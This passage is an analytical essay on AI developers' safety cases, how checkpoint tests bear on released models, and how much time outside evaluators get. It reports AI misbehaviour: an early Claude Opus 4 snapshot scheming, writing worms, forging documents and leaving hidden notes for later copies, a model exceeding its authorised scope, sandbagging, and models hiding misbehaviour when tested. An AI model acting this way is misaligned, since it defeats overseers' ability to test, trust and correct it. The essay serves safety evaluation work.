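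Anthropic released both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 at the worse rating, so it evidently did not require a rating of "very low". I think the change was honest and correct, but the public would learn more if Anthropic also said which rating would stop a release.

### Safety by comparison

Much of Anthropic's safety case for Opus 5.5 relies on comparisons with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for help with new ones. It places Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Anthropic had said that it held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so its judgement of Opus 5.5 is uncertain too.

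Anthropic (2026) had argued similarly in May that catastrophic risks from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 remained low because the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi accepts this argument but regrets that Anthropic used it as a reason to skip some of the manual tests. The post also warns that if a developer holds back a powerful model because it is dangerous, it can't then use that model as proof that a slightly weaker one is safe to release, though thezvi thinks this had probably not happened with Opus 4.8. A cheaper or faster model can also be more useful to an attacker even if it is no more capable. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi argues that the comparison makes sense only if Anthropic has confirmed that half the price and somewhat greater speed make no difference.

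Comparison with a stronger model works best for claims that a model can't do something. If the stronger model can't design a new weapon, a weaker model of the same kind probably can't either. Comparison works less well for claims about how a model tends to behave, because a less capable model can still behave worse. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 therefore needed their own alignment tests, which Anthropic ran.

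The verdict can also depend on how the developer words the threshold. Until spring 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for new weapons if it gave attackers significant help. Under the revised policy, it must be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic argues that the shortage of such experts is what limits the development of new weapons. In thezvi's view, the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and help with other obstacles should count too, because many other obstacles also protect the public. The change could affect the verdict on Mythos 5.1. The biologists who tested it typically rated its help as saving an expert meaningful time, which might count as significant help but is well short of replacing the expert.

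Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's AI researchers, and that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. Although the second claim uses a number, it still depends on a judgment about how much of any speed-up is due to AI rather than to more staff, better ideas or more computing power.

METR (2026) examined this part of the case before release. It had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the development of Opus 5.5, and whether the finished model would do so. METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it gave no opinion on alignment. Anthropic could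 edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. This check was much narrower than METR's review of the 2025 report, which covered the whole argument.

Anthropic uses weaker wording for its claims about Opus 5.5's safeguards. It says it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", and how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched. The safeguards also matter more than the alignment rating suggests, because Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often when Anthropic tested several models as agents without the extra protections it uses in real products.

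### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind led by Mary Phuong made a narrower argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. The team reasoned that a model needs two abilities to scheme successfully. One is stealth, the ability to get round the people and programs overseeing it. The other is situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and the setting it runs in. The team built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and none of the leading models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability. They argued that a model that does not succeed on these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use.

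An attraction of this inability argument is that it would hold even for a model with bad goals. Unlike Anthropic's third claim about Opus 4, it therefore doesn't require an audit of the model's goals. "Almost certainly" is also a stronger claim than "unlikely". The argument's weakest step is generalizing from sixteen artificial tasks to everything a model might do in real use. Sandbagging or weak elicitation could also distort the results.

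The argument also weakens as models improve. Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, records a success rate of almost 100% on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its stealth results were similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If scheming requires both situational awareness and stealth, weak stealth is still enough to support the argument, but the developer then has to rely on the five stealth tests rather than all sixteen.

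### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI applied the idea at an earlier stage, before a model has finished training. Its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, say that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who had criticised AI safety cases for starting with a finished model.

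The developer would have to show that it has reduced the chance of training the model to misbehave, can contain the model, and can detect misbehaviour during the run. The Indian Express reports that the developer would also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and that the run would be blocked if this rate reached a set level.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of who decides. Once the safety case is complete, another team member looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is answerable for the safety case, which counts in their performance review. Auditors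 are supposed to get enough access to check the claims, and the company must be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case.

The dissenting report resembles the adversarial review that Barrett and colleagues recommended, but the dissenter works for the company. The report's value depends on employees feeling free to write one that could damage the company. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In the same statement, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

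OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The guidelines explain how to make a safety case and who should review it, but they don't include a case for any particular model, so an outsider can't use them to judge whether a given training run was safe. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model by staff or customers.

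On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process that does cover those uses. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, and asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet rely fully on the model's good behaviour, so it depends more on containment. It needs more evidence of good behaviour as the model gets wider access. The advantage is that OpenAI gathers new evidence as the model changes, instead of depending on one set of early tests.

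Deciding whether evidence is sufficient takes judgement, and the people who decide have different powers at different stages. Under the September guidelines, one senior safety executive can stop a training run. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The November account says only that the advisory group "may" review a decision. It would be strange if a safety executive could veto a run inside a sealed research environment but not a public release, and OpenAI could fix this by extending the veto to releases.

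### The model OpenAI held back

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A model with this problem might, for example, have permission to work on one system and then act on another. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of holding back a model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

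The model failed on disposition because OpenAI could not support the claim that it would respect its limits. As in the "cannot rule out" decisions, the burden of proof was on the claim of safety. This time, though, OpenAI did not consider safeguards around the model an adequate substitute.

"Reliably" doesn't specify a failure rate. A model that exceeded its authority once in 100 tasks and one that did so once in 100,000 might both fail, or only the first might. Without a stated rate, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing, or whether its successor passed by a wide margin.

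The refusal still makes OpenAI's approvals of other models somewhat more informative, because the company has rejected at least one flagship model after review, at a real commercial cost.

### Where judgement replaced a threshold

| Argument | Version it concerns | Standard in the developer's words | Weakest step | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on sabotage, 2025 | Opus 4, with evidence from earlier snapshots | "Very low", not negligible | Opus 4 can't hide simple reasoning | Internal team and METR |
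| Anthropic on Opus 5.5, 2026 | Opus 5.5, compared with Mythos 5.1 | Misalignment risk "low"; CB-2 not reached | The earlier judgement was right and carries over | METR, on AI research |
| Google DeepMind on scheming, 2025 | Leading models of the time | "Almost certainly" incapable | Sixteen tests represent real use | Mainly its own researchers |
| OpenAI on each stage, 2026 | The model at that stage | Protections are "sufficient" | Someone has to decide what is sufficient | Internal groups and a board committee |

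None of these standards is expressed as a probability. Anthropic's limit, a doubling in the pace of research, comes closest to being measurable, but even that needs interpretation. The 2025 sabotage report received the broadest outside review, but no release depended on it. Kumari notes that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

Developers have reasons for relying on judgement. Anthropic's staff could not agree on a probability of sabotage, and giving a number they didn't believe would have been worse than giving none. OpenAI points out that new abilities bring new kinds of behaviour, so a limit designed for the previous model may measure the wrong thing. Tests also become too easy. Anthropic's usual tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the next danger level for autonomous AI research, so the company relied on a survey of employees.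 Employees know better than anyone whether the model could do their jobs, but many of them also want the launch to succeed. thezvi agreed that Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 under its existing protections, but thought that its system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's system was worse.

A score on a test that every new model passes is not better evidence than an expert's opinion. But an opinion can shift gradually without anyone having to admit it. A developer can make that harder by writing down in advance what would change its mind. METR asked Anthropic to be clearer about which evidence its conclusion depended on, and the table at the end of the 2025 report partly did this. One event in the table was an audited model unexpectedly attempting a seriously misaligned action that could raise the risk of catastrophe. The incidents of summer 2026 were at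 least similar, and Anthropic did lower its rating.

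## Can a test of an earlier checkpoint support the release of a later one?

A test can show that an earlier checkpoint was safe enough. To conclude the same of the released model, the developer also needs the premise that nothing relevant got worse between the two. Bridging evidence is evidence for this premise. A developer can easily pass over the premise in a single word, as Anthropic did when it called the checkpoint its biologists tested "representative" of Mythos 5.1.

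A small doubt about whether the earlier checkpoint's safety carried over to the released model can matter more than the test result. Suppose the earlier checkpoint has a 99.5% chance of being safe after testing, and there is a 3% chance that later training made a safe checkpoint unsafe. Ignoring the small chance that training made an unsafe checkpoint safe, the released model has about a 96.5% chance of being safe (0.995 × 0.97). If the harm from an unsafe model would be 99 times the benefit of a safe one, release requires a 99% chance of safety. To reach that, the developer would have to cut the chance that training made a safe checkpoint unsafe from 3% to about 0.5%.

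### When two sound findings form a chain

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two findings can each be sound and still not support the conclusion that people draw from them together. In one hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who review drafts from a search-based product catch 99% of the invented citations. These findings don't establish that the reviewed documents are reliable, because the product might still miss a decisive case in one request out of five. Neither study would reveal these omissions, since the questions required no searching and the lawyers looked only for invented citations.

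Something similar has happened in practice with legal research tools. Companies advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Researchers later found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds describes each finding by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period to which the result applies. Two findings can be chained only if all five fields match where the findings connect, or if separate evidence accounts for each difference. The table applies this requirement to a checkpoint and its successor.

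| Field | Test of the earlier checkpoint | Use of the released model | Possible bridging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Weights saved during training, without filters | Final weights, with a system prompt and filters | Both versions' results on the same tasks |
| Population | 300 prompts written by testers | Requests from millions of users, including attackers | A sample of requests from a limited preview |
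| Conditions | One attempt per task, no tools | Unlimited attempts, with web search and a command line | A test with the tools that users will have |
| Outcome | Correct answers to virology questions | Real help with making a weapon | An experiment on people working with and without the model |
| Period | One week in June | From September until the model is withdrawn | A later retest, or a rule for when to repeat the test |

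A shared product name does not narrow the gap between the test and real use. Testing the final weights would close only part of it, because the prompts, tools and outcome would still differ from those in real use.

Even findings that match in all five fields can produce a wrong estimate when combined. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers that a developer has collected from all the checkpoints of a training run, including the last. The final checkpoint gives harmful answers half as often as an earlier one, 50 times per million requests instead of 100. Together, these results suggest that only 5 harmful answers per million requests will get past the filter. But if the final checkpoint's harmful answers are better disguised, the filter might catch only 40% of them and let 30 through. The 90% average doesn't reflect this because most of the collected answers came from earlier checkpoints,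 whose harmful answers were easier to catch. Reynolds gives a similar example, in which the systems with the best benchmark scores make the mistakes that reviewers find hardest to catch.

Testing the earlier checkpoint more thoroughly doesn't help with this. Reynolds draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the claims differ about emeralds first examined after that date. A thousand clean tests of an early checkpoint likewise fit both the claim that the model doesn't sabotage its work and the claim that it doesn't do so until it is skilled enough to escape notice. Choosing between them takes evidence from later in training, or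 an understanding of how training changes the model.

Nor do clean results on five checkpoints from one run confirm the finding five times over, since the checkpoints resemble each other.

When a developer tests the released model directly, the new result replaces the old one, so the decision no longer depends on whether the earlier result still applies. Where this isn't practical, a developer can try to justify relying on the earlier result by releasing the same weights it tested, measuring how similar the two versions are, leaving a safety buffer, or arguing that the new version is an improvement.

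### Identical weights

The simplest way to ensure that test results apply to the released model is to release exactly the weights that were tested, which a developer can confirm by comparing the two files. But the developer then can't retrain the model to fix anything the tests uncover, because retraining would produce new weights.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of good past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that this could reasonably seem too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does. Evidence from before a change is therefore still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

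The condition about use matters because identical equipment can fail in a new setting. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4, and the first Ariane 5 broke up within a minute of its launch in 1996. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the reuse as a case where people wrongly believed the new environment was no more demanding than the old one. They also believe the same mathematics applies to one program in two environments as to two programs in one environment, so a developer that moves a tested model into a new product faces much the same problem as one that releases a later checkpoint.

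For a language model, the environment includes the software around it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) points out that an answer can be wrong because the system found an outdated document, retrieved the wrong memory or sent a hard question to a weak model. These parts of the system can all change while the weights stay the same.

### Measured similarity

If the weights differ, the developer can run both versions on the same inputs and grade each answer as a pass or a fail. Let D be the share of inputs on which the two versions get different grades. Whenever the new version fails, either the old version fails on that input too, or the grades differ. Therefore

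new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + D

Suppose the old version passed all 3,000 tests. The developer runs the new version on 300 of the same inputs, and it gets the same grade as the old version every time. By the rule of three, the old failure rate is below 0.1% and D is below 1%, so the new failure rate is below 1.1%.

Using the old results this way doesn't help. During the comparison, the new version passed 300 tests of its own, which by themselves put its failure rate below 1%. Adding the 3,000 old tests makes that bound slightly worse and also less certain, because each of the two estimates has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To keep 95% confidence in the combined bound, the developer would have to raise it to about 1.35%.

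The old results help only where comparing two answers is easier than grading one. Suppose only experts can grade the answers, but software can tell whether two answers differ in substance. The developer runs both versions on 30,000 new prompts, and the software finds that their answers differ on 600. Experts grade the new version's answers to those 600 and find no failures. The new version therefore never failed on the 30,000 prompts where the old one would have passed, so such failures occur on fewer than 0.01% of prompts. Adding the old version's 0.1% gives about 0.11%. Reaching the same figure by testing the new version alone would have required experts to grade about 2,700 answers instead of 600.

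The saving depends on the software detecting every change that matters. For example, correcting one temperature in a set of laboratory instructions could make a useless answer dangerous. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the comparison, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the few prompts on which the new version is worse.

Chance also complicates the comparison, because most models generate text partly at random, and the same version can respond differently to the same input. If a developer ran one version twice, and it failed at random 5% of the time, the two runs would get different grades on 9.5% of inputs. The formula would then give an upper bound of 14.5% on the failure rate, nearly three times the true rate.

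For agents, the comparison soon stops working. If two versions have a 1% chance of acting differently at each step, they will diverge in about 63% of 100-step tasks (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Once they diverge, they face different situations, so the developer has to judge the new version's results without comparing them to the old version's, which amounts to testing it again.

### Predicting scores from other scores

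A developer could also run a few benchmarks that are cheap to run on the new version and predict its scores on the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in scores. One roughly measures general ability, and the other separates models that are relatively stronger at coding and long documents from those that are relatively stronger at web research and competition mathematics.

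Their software, BenchPress, uses this pattern to fill in missing scores. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested it on 27 models as though each had just been released, using only older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true score.

| Known scores for the new model | DeepSeek-R1 | Median of all 27 models |
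|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because each known score counts as a prediction with no error. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had 40 scores in the collection, ten of which were known. If BenchPress predicted the other 30, the median of all 40 errors falls about a third of the way up the 30 real ones, so about two-thirds of the real predictions were off by more than 5.1%. The effect is greater for Grok 3 Beta, which had only 21 scores. With ten zeros and eleven real errors, the median is the smallest real error, so the reported 0.9% is the error of the best prediction out of eleven.

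When a model may be close to a dangerous level, the typical error matters less than the occasional large one. The range around a BenchPress prediction has to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. If the predicted score is 60, the true score could be anywhere from the mid-40s to the mid-70s.

Safety may also be harder to predict than skill. The researchers matched each benchmark with the one whose scores correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.97, but the lowest was 0.62, between a safety benchmark and a coding test, which accounts for less than 40% of the variation in scores. One benchmark is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because a developer can change how willing a model is to refuse without much affecting how well it codes.

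Two checkpoints from one training run should resemble each other more than two companies' models do, so predictions from one to the other would probably be more accurate. But BenchPress is unreliable for models that don't closely resemble any other in the collection, and a model with an unexpected dangerous ability might well be one of those. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't claim that predictions make benchmarks unnecessary. They built a tool that estimates how reliable each prediction is, and the median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable. A developer could use these ratings to decide which tests to repeat first.

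### Safety buffers

A safety buffer, the margin between a test's alarm level and the dangerous level, can allow for later training as well as for weak elicitation. The developer needs to set the alarm so that

alarm level + largest likely gain before release < dangerous level

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it scored 80 on some test, and the developer sets the alarm at 50, leaving a buffer of 30 points. If scores have never risen by more than 10 points a month, a version released two months after a checkpoint that scored just under 50 should score no more than 70. If the developer predicts the checkpoint's score instead of measuring it, the buffer also has to cover the prediction error, which for BenchPress could easily be another 13 points.

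The weak point is the estimate of the largest likely gain. Past gains don't limit future ones, and a new training technique or better tools could bring several months' progress at once. The dangerous level is also uncertain, and the method works only for abilities that increase along a scale. It is hard to set an alarm level for a model's willingness to sabotage research, for example, since a model might behave perfectly until it sees an opportunity.

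Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, relied on a buffer between one round of tests and the next, and did not require tests of the final model. Google DeepMind also said it used a buffer, though in 2024 it had apparently not yet decided how large the buffer should be. OpenAI's framework at that time relied instead on testing the model it planned to release.

Testing the final model makes the argument shorter and stronger, because the developer doesn't have to estimate how the model changed after the test, but it is hard to find the time. OpenAI reportedly rushed its tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to avoid delaying the launch. For o1 later that year, it tested an earlier checkpoint that did worse on some tests of ability than the preview version that was already public. A company that plans to test the final model and then runs out of time has neither a proper test nor a buffer, so it could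 miss a danger that wasn't obvious.

A careful test of an earlier checkpoint can be better than a hurried test of the final one if little has changed in between. The type of training that remains matters as well as the amount. A checkpoint with 90% of the pre-training and all the same post-training would probably be very similar to the final model, but one with 30% of its post-training still to come might not be.

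A buffer will also eventually stop working, because as models improve, the earlier checkpoint itself will set off the alarm. The developer then has to treat the successor as dangerous or test it directly, because the earlier result can no longer show that it is safe. The developer will also be under pressure to move the alarm closer to the dangerous level, which shrinks the buffer when it matters most. Anthropic's revised policy of 2024 kept only a weak form of the buffer.

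### A successor thought to be better

Developers often say that a new model is safer than the last one. If so, the old model's record should give a cautious estimate of the new one's safety. Regulators accept similar arguments in other fields. French law requires that a change to a railway leave it at least as safe overall as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simpler approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to ones already on the market. The EU's guidance for AI developers has a comparable category for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

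The grounds for claiming an improvement vary in strength. Salako and colleagues discuss several:

- The makers used better methods. This shows that their products are better on average, but a particular one may still be unusually bad.
- The makers removed known faults. This usually helps, but a repair sometimes introduces new faults.
- The makers added an independent safety device to the old system. The new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed and the device doesn't prevent it.

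The last of these gives the strongest argument, and its AI equivalent is adding a filter around unchanged weights. Retraining is more like removing known faults, but its effects are harder to contain because the model uses the same weights for everything else it does.

Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much such a belief is worth. Suppose we know that the old system fails once in 1,000 uses, and we are 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the other 10% of cases, nothing we have assumed rules out a system that fails every time. The highest expected failure rate consistent with our beliefs is therefore

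0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

This is a hundred times the old rate. Even 99% confidence in the improvement only brings it down to about 0.011.

Nobody seriously expects the new system to fail every time, and a few tests can rule that out. The next table assumes slightly weaker beliefs: 99% confidence that the old failure rate was no higher than 0.001, and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse. The middle column gives the worst case that Littlewood and colleagues calculated. The last column uses a simpler, less cautious method that ignores the old system and treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing.

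| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case expected failure rate, using the old system's record | Expected failure rate from the new tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The old system's record makes a large difference after ten new tests but none after 1,000, so it is most useful when a developer can run only a few. Beyond 1,000 tests, the middle column stops improving, because a system that is "no worse" than its predecessor may be exactly as bad. This limit disappears if the old system had a real chance of being free of faults, which is plausible for a simple program that shuts down a reactor but not for a large language model.

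A related mistake is to treat the old system's record as though it belonged to the new one. An engineer who is certain that the new system is better might start from the range of failure rates that seemed possible for the old system, then update it as the new system passes its tests. Littlewood and colleagues show that this method is too optimistic, even though it seems cautious. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 0.001 and the new system passes 100,000 tests. The engineer's method gives a failure rate of about 0.000009, while the worst case is 0.000026, nearly three times as high. The worst case is higher because the new system may be better than a bad predecessor by just enough to pass the tests. This possibility matters for developers who retrain a model until it passes.

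For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious confidence figure, since programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. But without any new tests, 50% confidence gives a worst-case failure rate of about one half. An AI developer could instead base the figure on its own history. If each of its last ten versions was safer than the one before, which few developers could claim, a standard rule of thumb gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next will be safer too.

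### Abilities, inabilities and behaviour

How well an early result carries over also depends on what the test found. If an early checkpoint can help design a weapon, the final model probably can too, because developers train models to become more capable. But a model that can't do so at an early checkpoint may learn how in later training. Suppose later training removes an existing ability in 2% of cases and adds a missing one in 15%. If the test finds the ability, there is a 98% chance that the final model has it, but if the test doesn't find it, there is only an 85% chance that the final model lacks it, even with a perfect test.

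A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an earlier checkpoint can start work on safeguards before the final weights are ready. But the final model may have a dangerous ability that didn't show up in the early test, so a developer that relies on that test to rule one out risks releasing the model without the safeguards it needs.

Models sometimes lose abilities. Abbas and colleagues cite research going back to 1999 on "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained on new material gets worse at what it had learned before. They also point out that a general-purpose model's behaviour can change between releases even while its overall abilities improve. But a final model that no longer shows a dangerous ability may still have it and have learned to refuse, which is why developers test helpful-only versions.

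Further training erodes a model's good behaviour more easily than its abilities. Retraining a model for a customer's particular purpose involves very little training compared with the developer's own, but Bowen and colleagues list it among the ways that refusals can fail. The amount of training between two checkpoints is therefore a poor guide to how differently they will behave. A developer that ran its alignment tests before a final, short round of post-training has good reason to rerun at least some of them.

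Bad behaviour that appears early and then disappears is the hardest case to judge. Later training may have removed the cause, or it may only have taught the model not to show the behaviour during tests. Suppose the developer thinks before the final test that there is an 80% chance that the cause has gone and a 20% chance that the model is hiding it. A model without the problem passes the final test 95% of the time, and a model that hides it passes 60% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the problem remains is

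(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The pass has lowered the chance from 20% to only 14%.

It helps if the developer knows what caused the behaviour, as Anthropic probably did with the deceptive persona in early snapshots of Claude Opus 4. Removing the influence of the training data responsible would weaken the model's tendency to deceive. Training the model not to talk like a deceptive AI when tested could produce an equally clean test result, but it would be much weaker evidence that the problem had gone.

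## Which versions have been tested before release, and can outsiders check?

Developers often test the final version of a model themselves, but outside evaluators usually get an earlier one, so the independent evidence tends to be about a different set of weights from the one people use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, records that Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5), xAI (Grok-4) and the Chinese company Z.ai (GLM-4.6) ran their last safety tests on the versions they released. Some of this information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey, and the public can't confirm it.

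The table covers eleven outside tests. Many of the access times come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. The Future of Life Institute gives the same date for Sonnet 4.5 and a similar period for GPT-5.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Version tested | Access | Test of the final version |
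|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | METR, Apollo Research and others | Near-final checkpoint | Unclear | OpenAI ran some of its own tests on it |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | Early snapshot | Unclear | By Anthropic |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Early checkpoint at first | 3 weeks of testing | Outside testers also received launch candidates |
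| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Early snapshot | From 7 days before launch | By Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Early snapshot | 8 days | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Pre-release version | 3 working days | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints | Less than 12 days | No formal assessment of any version |
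| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Pre-release version | 10 business days | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, late 2026 | METR | Early version, stronger at AI research | Unclear | Unclear |

GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose outside testers clearly received the final version too. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. Under EU guidance, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most tests, and perhaps only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long.

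The time outside testers get with a model hasn't steadily increased. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, but six months later UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers had between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks with Grok-4. Google and xAI didn't name these testers, so outsiders can't ask them what they found.

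### The two checkpoints of o1

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) warned that figures for the production model might "vary slightly", but the original card didn't say which version each test had used. It also said that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", without giving their results.

Readers soon noticed that o1 seemed to do worse than its preview version on several tests. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon explained that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi objected that these tests were meant to find out whether the released model was dangerous.

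On 19 December OpenAI (2024) added a passage that named the two checkpoints used in testing. The company had run its own tests of refusals, jailbreaks and deceptive reasoning on the version released on 5 December. The outside testing and the dangerous-capability tests had used a "near-final" checkpoint. OpenAI said these results carried over to the released version because later training had made only small improvements to how well the model followed instructions and formats, and the base model was the same.

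According to the passage, the disappointing jailbreak results came from the released model, and METR tested an older checkpoint. This means thezvi was partly wrong, because he had assumed that the jailbreak results came from an old checkpoint and that METR had probably tested the final model. The card left out the versions, so a careful reader could make both mistakes.

OpenAI's reason is plausible for some tests, but weak for tests of a model's abilities as an agent. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for instance because the model didn't use its tools correctly. Better instruction following would fix such failures. Suppose a checkpoint succeeds at 40% of tasks and fails at 60%. If 70% of the failures are spurious and later training turns half of those into successes, the success rate rises to 61%. The same training might hardly change the model's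 knowledge of virology, so OpenAI could have carried over the results of a knowledge test with more confidence.

OpenAI had also launched an improved o1 on 17 December, two days before it added the explanation, and the card doesn't cover that version.

OpenAI was clearer about its next reasoning model. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, only the red teaming (attacks by hired testers) and two persuasion studies used a near-final checkpoint, and all other tests used the final model. OpenAI judged that the earlier results "remain valid". This gap is much smaller, but readers still have to trust OpenAI's judgement because they can't examine the grounds for it.

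### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for scheming, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card that May. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. These attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

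Anthropic did not release that snapshot. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour and traced it to a broader fault. The snapshot followed harmful instructions in a system prompt too readily, and Anthropic had only partly fixed this when Apollo ran its tests. After further training, Anthropic concluded from related internal tests that the final model behaved about as well as other models already in use, and released it.

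Early testing worked as it should here, because an outsider found a serious problem while there was still time to fix it and the developer published the embarrassing result. But the evidence that the problem had gone came from Anthropic's tests, and Apollo did not report a second round on the final model. The further training could have hidden the behaviour without removing its cause, though Anthropic's account of the cause makes that less likely. Repeating Apollo's tests and adding some that Anthropic hadn't seen would have provided better evidence.

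OpenAI argued that o1's good test results still applied after more training, and Anthropic argued that Opus 4's bad results no longer did. Both arguments may be right. But a developer that decides case by case whether training has changed a model enough to matter will be tempted to keep the results it likes. It could avoid this by deciding before testing which later changes to the model would require new tests, whatever the first results are.

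### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight full working days with the second checkpoint before launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter.

According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model very often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without designing new experiments. These would have taken a long time, so Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment.

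Apollo didn't offer "no extreme misbehaviour" as even a mild pass. The results are weak evidence of safety if a scheming model would have produced them too. When the developer bears the burden of proof, it needs other evidence to make up for a missing assessment. Anthropic had other evidence, including its own audit, and released the model on schedule.

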